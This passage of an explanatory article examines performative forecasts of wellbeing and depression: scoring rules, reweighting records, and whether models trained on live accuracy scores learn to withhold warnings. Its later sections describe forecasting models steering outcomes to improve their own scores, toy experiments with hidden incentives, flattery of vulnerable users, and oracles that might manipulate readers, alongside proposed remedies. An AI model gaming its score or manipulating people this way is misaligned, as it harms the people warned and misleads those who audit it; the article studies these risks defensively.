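Small probabilities make the rule noisy. The table shows what happens if a lottery keeps some of the 1,000 people out of therapy.

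| Chance of no therapy | People without therapy | Extra unhappy people | Each of their scores is multiplied by | Margin on the 60% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 2 | 4 points |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 10 | 10 points |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 100 | 30 points |

In the last row, the forecaster's pay depends heavily on ten people. If two more of them than expected stay well, a correct forecast of 60% looks 20 percentage points too high, and the rule multiplies each of those ten scores by 100. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss to whoever pays the forecaster grows without limit as the probability of an action approaches zero, so a budget sets a minimum probability. If a score could cost the payer at most $50 before it is multiplied, and the budget is $1,000, every action needs at least a 5% chance.

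People must also be willing to follow the lottery's result. In Chen and colleagues' example, a manager choosing between two software developers must be ready to hire the slower one if the lottery selects that one. They concede that this isn't credible, because managers prefer faster developers. The student would probably go to her sister's whatever the result. A clinic can more easily keep to a lottery for places, especially if it has too few of them. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making*, also consider asking one expert to recommend an action. That can reveal which action is best, but it doesn't check what would have happened under the others.

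### Reweighting the records

Most services have no lottery, only records of people who chose for themselves. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) sets out a way to use such records. It cites a review that found 13 studies of forecasts for specified treatments, none of which had assessed how well the forecasts performed.

Their method imitates a world in which everyone took the same course. To check forecasts for a year without therapy, an auditor tracks each person in the records until they start therapy and ignores what happens to them afterwards, which statisticians call censoring. The people who remain are unrepresentative, because most of those in the worst trouble have started therapy. The auditor therefore weights each remaining person by 1 divided by the probability that someone with the same history would have stayed out of therapy for that long.

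The earlier example of 200 people, half severe cases and half mild, shows why the weights matter. Of the 100 who did not have therapy, 42 became unhappy, although the correct forecast without therapy was 60%.

| | Stayed out of therapy | Chance of staying out | Weight | Unhappy | Unhappy after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 20 of 100 | 20% | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Mild cases | 80 of 100 | 80% | 1.25 | 24 | 30 |
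| Total | 100 of 200 | – | – | 42 | 120 |

After weighting, 120 of 200 people are unhappy, which is 60%. The 20 severe cases who stayed at home now represent all 100.

The weights can also change during the year. Suppose a woman had an 80% chance of staying out of therapy for the first three months. Her distress then got worse, which lowered her chance to 50% for the next three. If she is still without therapy after six months, her probability of staying out that long was 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so she counts as 2.5 people.

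With these weights, the auditor can calculate the usual measures. To check calibration, she can sort people into ten groups by forecast and compare the average forecast in each group with the weighted share who became unhappy. To measure discrimination, Keogh and Van Geloven use the c-index, which is similar to the AUC but measures how often, in a pair of people, the one who became ill sooner had the higher forecast. They also give a weighted Brier score.

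In a test on simulated patients, where everyone's outcome without treatment could also be generated, the method correctly identified both good and bad forecasts. Looking only at patients who had actually gone untreated made a correct model seem badly calibrated and worse than giving everyone the average risk.

They then applied it to 43,190 people who had joined the waiting list for a liver transplant in the United States. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. Their model put the average risk at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, both close to the weighted results. But the c-index was 0.75 without a transplant and only 0.56 with one, so although the model could predict how many people would do badly after a transplant, its predictions of which ones were not much better than guessing.

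### What the weights assume

These results are reliable only if the assumptions behind the weights hold, most importantly that the records include everything that affects both whether people get treatment and how they fare. If nobody had recorded severity for the 200 people, all 100 who stayed at home would have the same weight, and the result would still be 42%. The auditor would wrongly mark down a correct forecast, and she couldn't discover her mistake from the records.

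The method also needs every kind of person to have some chance of following the course being checked. If all the severe cases had gone to therapy, nobody would be left to represent them. If two had stayed at home, each would count as 50 people, and one person's good or bad year would move the estimate by 25 points. *Causal inference for calibrated scaling interventions on time-to-event processes* (2025) reports this problem in simulations of a related method. When a treatment plan was unrealistic for some people, a few of them received very large weights, and the confidence intervals missed the true value too often. Keogh and Van Geloven advise auditors to check only those courses that a sufficiently large group has followed.

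Finally, the course must mean much the same thing for everyone, and the auditor must have the right model of who gets treatment. When Keogh and Van Geloven deliberately broke one assumption at a time, their estimates became biased, sometimes markedly for calibration. In one set of simulations, the estimates were still closer to the truth than a simple analysis of untreated people in 58 of 64 comparisons. That is a good reason to prefer the method, but it doesn't show how large the error would be in real records.

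### Three methods, one set of New Zealanders

Heart disease records give some idea of how large it could be. In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) used records of 453,451 New Zealanders from the PREDICT study to forecast the risk of heart disease and stroke under five possible changes. They compared three methods. The simplest altered an entry in an ordinary model, for example from "smoker" to "ex-smoker". The second estimated the effect of the change by reweighting the records, and the third took the effect from published studies.

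The table gives the risk with each change divided by the risk without it, so a figure below 1 means that the change helps.

| Change | Altering the entry | Reweighting the records | Published studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
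| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The methods roughly agree about smoking but disagree on whether blood pressure drugs help. Among people with untreated high blood pressure, the median five-year risk was 3.9%. Drugs would lower it to 2.9% according to published studies but raise it to 4.5% according to the reweighted records. Lin and colleagues call an increase implausible and attribute it to differences between patients that the weighting did not remove.

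The difference between the reweighted figure of 1.16 and the published 0.73 may also be partly due to chance, since the reweighted figure's 95% confidence interval (0.69 to 1.62) includes 0.73. Only about a quarter of the patients had a follow-up visit within two years, so the estimates are based on far fewer people than the size of the study suggests. The published figures also may not be exactly right for New Zealand.

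An auditor who uses weights to check forecasts relies on the same assumptions that Lin and colleagues used to make them. With the weights from this study, she would probably have judged a forecast of 2.9% with drugs to be far too low. She could tell from decades of trials of blood pressure drugs that something was wrong, but she would have no such check for confiding in a friend or changing courses, which hardly anyone has tested in trials.

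Another check compares a forecaster's predictions over time, so it needs no unseen outcomes. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that if a patient follows a treatment and nothing else changes, the model's estimate of her risk at the next visit should match the risk it earlier predicted with treatment. One common kind of model fails this test because it counts the benefit of blood pressure drugs twice, once for the drugs and again for the lower blood pressure they cause. The team found this fault when they applied such a model to British patients' records, and fixed it by continuing to use each patient's blood pressure from before treatment.

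A wellbeing model could make the same mistake. It might forecast that therapy will cut a woman's risk to 20% and then, once therapy has lowered her distress score, put her risk at 10%. The check would expose the contradiction, but it can't show that 20% was right, because a forecaster who kept repeating a wrong number would also pass.

### Scoring only the gap

Even if an auditor has good data on every action, squared error rewards a forecaster for steering people towards predictable outcomes, because it includes q(1 − q), the error that remains when the forecast equals q, the true risk for the action people took. Boeken and colleagues propose leaving that part out and scoring only the squared gap between the forecast and q.

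Nobody knows the true risk, but an auditor can estimate the gap from a group of people who received the same forecast. Let fₐ be the forecast for action a, nₐ the number of people who took that action, and p̂ₐ the share of them who became unhappy. The score is the average over all people of

(p̂ₐ − fₐ)² − p̂ₐ(1 − p̂ₐ)/(nₐ − 1),

where a is the action each person took. Lower is better. The second term corrects for sampling noise. Even if 60% is exactly right, the share in a group of 100 will usually be a few points off, which adds 0.0024 to the squared gap on average. The second term estimates that amount and removes it. At least two people must take an action for the formula to work.

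Suppose the forecaster tells the 1,000 people "60% without therapy, 20% with it", and a lottery keeps 100 of them out of therapy.

| Action | Forecast | People | Became unhappy | Squared gap | Sampling noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 20% | 900 | 189 (21%) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | −0.0001 |
| No therapy | 60% | 100 | 56 (56%) | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | −0.0009 |

The average score over all 1,000 people is about −0.0002. A score below zero only means that the results happened to be closer to the forecast than they usually would be by chance. Over many such groups, a correct forecast scores zero on average. If the forecaster had said 99% without therapy, her score would have been about 0.018, so exaggerating now worsens her score.

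The gap score removes the reward for steering. For the applicant to the selective clinic, a false forecast of 15% beat an honest one on squared error. The gap score favors the honest forecast, which averages zero, over the false one, which averages 0.01. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem covers rules that score one person's outcome at a time and the gap score needs a group. The gap score still works if hearing the forecast makes people feel worse, as long as some forecast stays true once people hear it.

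The gap score doesn't penalize a lie about an action nobody takes, as the example of the lonely student shows. If the forecaster tells 100 such students the truth, they move in with their sisters and her average score is zero. If she lies about the sisters' houses, they stay in their flats, where her forecast of 90% is correct, and her average score is again zero. She no longer gains by lying, but she loses nothing either.

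The score also doesn't help with a warning that gives only one number. A forecast of 60% leads everyone to go to therapy and has a gap of 40 points, while a forecast of 59% leads nobody to go and has a gap of one point.

It also cannot separate the effect of therapy from differences in who goes to therapy. On the original records of the 200 people, it gives a better score to the misleading "42% with therapy, 42% without" than to the correct forecast, as squared error does, unless the auditor scores severe and mild cases separately.

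With a lottery, both the gap score and Chen and colleagues' rule reward honesty about every action, but to different degrees. If 10% of people go without therapy, a forecaster who says 99% when she believes 60% loses 0.015 on the gap score. If only 1% go without, she loses 0.0015, which she might not notice. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, she would lose about 0.15 on average in both cases, but at 1% her score would vary so much by chance that detecting the loss could take many thousands of people.

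## Would a machine scored on accuracy learn to withhold warnings?

A human forecaster would say 59% instead of 60% only if she had worked out that the lower number scores better, but a machine learning model can learn to say 59% without any information about therapy or thresholds if its training favours forecasts that have scored well. This depends on whether a forecast's effect on the outcome enters the training signal, the feedback used to adjust the model.

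### Training on old records

Suppose a developer trains a model on the records of people like the hundred with the sharp threshold. Nobody warned these people, and 60% of them became unhappy. The training program compares the model's forecast F with each recorded outcome y and adjusts F slightly to reduce (F − y)². The model ends up forecasting 60%. The outcomes were recorded before training began, so no forecast could change them, and a forecast of 59% would not score better. When a clinic starts to use the model, everyone hears 60% and goes to therapy. The model's average squared error is then a poor 0.32, but the training program never uses that figure.

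Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this separation into a design principle. They call training "consequence-invariant" if it depends only on a fixed set of data and the developer's starting assumptions. That excludes using results after release to adjust the model or choose its successors. Under assumptions about how training works, they prove that such training is unlikely to produce a model whose forecasts cause serious harm through many coordinated errors. The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by poor data. A model would still fail to warn the people at highest risk if therapy had already made such people look safe in the fixed records used to train it.

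Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, raises another possible exception. A model trained only on historical data might still steer outcomes once it operates in a setting where it can detect its own influence. Hudson presents this as a possibility, not something anyone has observed.

### Retraining on the results

Most developers eventually retrain their models, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes retraining as machine learning's main response when a model changes its own data. The new data include outcomes that the forecasts have altered, but the program normally treats each outcome y as fixed. The slope of (F − y)² is then 2(F − y), so the program lowers the forecast after someone stays well and raises it after someone becomes unhappy. This slope doesn't account for how a different forecast would have changed y. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions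 such training leads to a fixed point, not to the forecast with the best score.

The model therefore gets no reward for steering, but it can stop warning people anyway. Suppose the developer starts with a forecast of 60% and each year moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest result. In the first year everyone goes to therapy, 20 of the hundred become unhappy, and the forecast drops to 56%. The next hundred people do nothing, 60 become unhappy, and the forecast rises to 56.4%, then to 56.8% the year after. If exactly 60 in every later hundred become unhappy, the forecast gets closer to 60% each year but never reaches it, so nobody goes to therapy again.

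In practice, a year with unusually many unhappy people would sometimes push the forecast over 60%, and people would get one useful warning before the forecast dropped another four points. A developer who replaced the whole forecast each year would warn people every second year, so the more cautious method of retraining does more harm here.

### Learning from the score

A program trained by reinforcement learning instead tries various forecasts and makes the ones that score well more likely. If it forecasts 60% for some groups and 59% for others, and the average errors are 0.32 and 0.24 respectively, it shifts towards 59%. The training signal includes the effect of the forecast, because the program is comparing outcomes that different forecasts brought about.

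Oesterheld and colleagues point out that other methods do the same. A program can learn the average score that follows each possible forecast and then output the forecast with the best average. It can also try different training settings and keep those whose models score best in use, even if each model learns by ordinary retraining.

People can also create the incentive when they choose between models. Suppose a health service tries two models on 100 people each, and the only difference is that one outputs 59% and the other 60%. The service will nearly always find the first more accurate and keep it, so it can end up choosing fewer warnings without anyone intending to or realizing it.

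Some researchers would deliberately include the forecast's effect in training. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data those models produce. If a developer measured performance by squared error alone, that aim would lead to 59%.

The table gives the forecast that each method leads to, with the number who become unhappy out of 100.

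| Training method | Does the forecast's effect enter the signal? | Sharp threshold at 60% | Gradual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records of people nobody warned | No | 60% (20 unhappy) | 60% (36 unhappy) |
| Retraining in small steps | Only through the changed outcomes | Just under 60% in most years (60 unhappy) | 43% (43 unhappy) |
| Reinforcement learning, or selection by live scores | Yes | Just under 60% (60 unhappy) | 44% (42 unhappy) |

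### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

If people respond gradually, we can work out which way a machine trained on live scores would shift its forecasts. Let R(F) be the risk that results from publishing F, and R′(F) the rate at which that risk changes as F rises. The squared error is smallest where

F − R(F) = R′(F) × (F − ½).

Ordinary retraining stops where the left side is zero. When people heed warnings, R′(F) is negative, so a machine that maximizes its score would overstate the risks it forecasts below 50% and understate those it forecasts above 50%.

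Most warnings of depression concern risks below 50%. Suppose a clinic offers therapy to everyone with a forecast of 35% or more, and a man has a 30% risk that therapy would cut to 10%. If the model outputs 30%, he gets no therapy and its expected squared error is 0.21. If it outputs 35%, he gets therapy and its expected squared error is 0.15. A model trained on live scores would therefore learn to overstate the risk for people like him. He would benefit, but he might take a therapy place from someone at higher risk.

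For squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability depends on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast and how far the forecast is from 50%. Their simulations of yes-or-no forecasts covered only cases where a higher forecast makes the event more likely. If raising the forecast by one percentage point raised the risk by 0.4 points, the gap could reach 20 points. If it lowered the risk by 0.4 points, as when people heed warnings, the gap could never exceed about 7 points.

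They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response patterns. The straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is about the same as moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small if there is a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction. However, these rules must penalise the same error far more heavily at some risks than at others, so a model might learn to predict badly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, such as no depression, mild depression and severe depression, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

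Chan studied a case closer to a wellbeing warning, where confident forecasts push the true probability towards 50%. If someone's risk starts at 80%, the forecast with the lowest squared error in his model is about 68%, even though that forecast would lower the risk only to about 76%. He then added audits that fine a forecaster for misreporting the original risk, with larger average fines for larger misreports. Heavier fines brought the best forecast closer to the original risk, but under a strictly proper rule they never made the two equal unless the original risk was exactly 0, 50% or 100%.

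Paying a flat fee and relying entirely on the audits worked in Chan's model, but he doubts it would work for algorithms, since it is unclear how anyone would fine one. A developer could subtract the fine from the model's training score, but the auditor would still have to know the original risk, which is hard to observe once people have acted.

### Experiments with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether models would learn to make their own task easier. In one simulation, a model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round would be zero. A forecast just above 0.5 therefore increased the model's error in the current round by about 0.25 on average, but made the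 next round easier.

Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, but population-based training often did. That method runs several models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A model that happened to make high second forecasts had an easier next round, so it was more likely to survive. The problem was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement. The researchers changed only the method of choosing models and kept the same measure of accuracy.

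In their second simulation, one choice gave less reward immediately but more in the next round. They set the learning algorithms to ignore future rewards, so the algorithms should have avoided that choice. Population-based training again often failed to avoid it. So did Q-learning, which involved no selection among models. In three of five runs, Q-learning settled into making that choice about 80–90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its last choice, it tended to make that choice in the same round that it received the delayed reward from having made it before.

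Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that recommends articles. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change more and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in models with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak models may pass a test for this effect and stronger ones fail it.

They proposed moving the models between copies of the environment, so that when one model makes the next round easier, another model benefits. This worked well in the first two simulations but not for the news service. It also wouldn't stop a wellbeing model from learning to output 59%, because the benefit comes from the same outcome that the forecast is scored on, before anyone can move the model.

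These were toy experiments, and much of the later work consists of arguments rather than experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, warns that an AI system built to maximise its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. Hudson tested a possible remedy, also in a toy setting.

### Making models compete

In Hudson's design, two or more models each give a forecast for every action, and their scores depend on how they compare. With two models, a person takes the action with the lowest risk that either model forecasts. Each model's score is then the other model's squared error minus its own. If a and b are the two forecasts for that action and q is its true risk, the first model's expected score is

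(b − q)² − (a − q)².

The unavoidable error, q(1 − q), is the same for both models and cancels out. A model can't gain by steering someone towards a more predictable outcome, because the other model's error falls by the same amount.

The lonely student's risk is 30% if she moves in with her sister and 90% if she stays in her flat. If both models forecast these risks correctly, she moves and each model's expected score is zero. If one model falsely puts the risk of moving at 95%, she relies on the other model's 30% and still moves. The first model's expected score is then −0.42 and the second's is 0.42. If both models put the risk of moving at 95%, she stays in her flat and both expected scores are zero, but either model could raise its own to 0.42 by switching to 30%. Training that rewards higher scores would therefore tend to move the models away from the shared false forecast.

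Hudson proves that if all the models know the true probabilities and none can improve its score by changing only its own forecasts, the person takes the best action and the models' forecasts for that action are correct. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules, in which one model's gain is always another's loss, can guarantee this. Ordinary accuracy scores are therefore unlikely to produce honesty by accident.

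The proof assumes that people choose actions by a suitable rule and that the forecast affects the outcome only through that choice, so it doesn't cover a warning that itself makes someone feel worse. It also gives no firm guarantee about actions that nobody takes. Hudson notes that a model can sometimes improve its score by exposing another's wild forecast, but both models could still give the hundred people the forecast "99% if you carry on, 20% if you have therapy". To expose the 99%, one model would have to forecast a risk below 20% for carrying on, so that people chose to carry on. That forecast would be more than 40 points from the true 60%, while 99% is only 39 points away.

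Choosing at random among a few acceptable actions would fix this. Unlike the rule of Chen and colleagues, which requires every action to have some chance of being chosen, Hudson's method can exclude actions that would be terrible for the person.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training program deliberately accounted for how each forecast would change the decision, so the model was fully exposed to the incentive to steer it. A model trained in the usual way became the most accurate about the actions the simulated decision maker took, but its accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results also stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

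In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training with two differing forecasts removed this behavior faster and more completely than just taking away the incentive. Hudson notes that nobody has yet tried the method on real-world data, and that the proof assumes all the models have the same information.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

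*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to keep a forecast's influence on people from affecting its score. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed it for far more powerful systems that might manipulate people through their answers, but it would also suit a wellbeing forecaster. After the model makes a forecast, a lottery decides whether people will read it. In a small share of cases nobody does, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. In all other cases people read the forecast, and the model's score is zero whatever happens.

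They call this a counterfactual oracle, because the best-scoring forecast is the one that would be right if nobody read it. For the hundred people, that forecast is 60%. A forecast of 59% would slightly worsen the model's score in the hidden cases and would not improve it in the others. The hidden cases act as a holdout group and are also the model's only source of training signal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A forecast changed a company's profit if people read it. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody read but stayed above zero for the forecasts people read. An auditor who looked only at published forecasts would have judged the network inaccurate, although it had learned what its designers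 wanted.

The design has two practical drawbacks for wellbeing warnings. If the lottery hides 5% of forecasts, a service that makes 1,000 a year gets only 50 results to train on. Warnings from other sources can also affect those results. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second system after hiding the first one's answer, because the first system would then learn to predict a world in which people read the second answer. If a student's doctor warns her after the university has hidden its own forecast, the university's model has the same problem.

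*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which warnings are hidden only inside the machine's model of the world, so no real student would have to go without one. But then no real student's year could be used to check the machine's forecast of what happens when a warning goes unread, so that forecast would be only as good as the model.

### Forecasters of mood and depression today

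The depression algorithm in the predictD trial is the clearest example of a forecaster whose warnings people acted on. Researchers built it before the trial began, so the patients' responses couldn't have trained it to lower its forecasts.

*A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of forecasting mental health from smartphone sensors. Researchers normally make such comparisons on data they have already collected, so every method is scored on the same outcomes and no forecast can affect them. *OAK-Mind* (2026) uses several language-model agents to infer changes in mental health from passive sensing, which is data that devices record without asking the person anything. It does this without training, so accuracy scores can't adjust the model directly. They could still influence the system if a developer tried several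 versions on real users and kept the one that scored best.

Phone-based forecasters could make this problem more likely, because some of them predict only a short way ahead. The comparison draws on an earlier paper that forecasts the next day's stress, health and happiness. A developer who predicts depression over a year gets one round of results a year, but one who predicts tomorrow's mood could retrain or replace a model hundreds of times in that year. Each short-range forecast would probably have a smaller effect, though.

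Language models may also learn to withhold bad news for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Bengio and colleagues note that developers commonly train them further on evaluators' preferences, which rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. They list flattery among the harms such models can cause, including unwarranted agreement with psychologically vulnerable users. If users prefer to hear that they will be fine, a model trained on their approval could learn to tell them so even when that makes it less accurate.

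None of the studies cited here shows a wellbeing forecaster in use that has learned to withhold warnings. A service could look for signs of this by checking for an unusual number of forecasts just below the level at which it offers help. It could also train a copy of the model only on people who received no warning, and compare its forecasts with the current model's. If the copy puts a student's risk at 65% and the current model puts it at 59%, the service should find out why before it decides she doesn't need a call.
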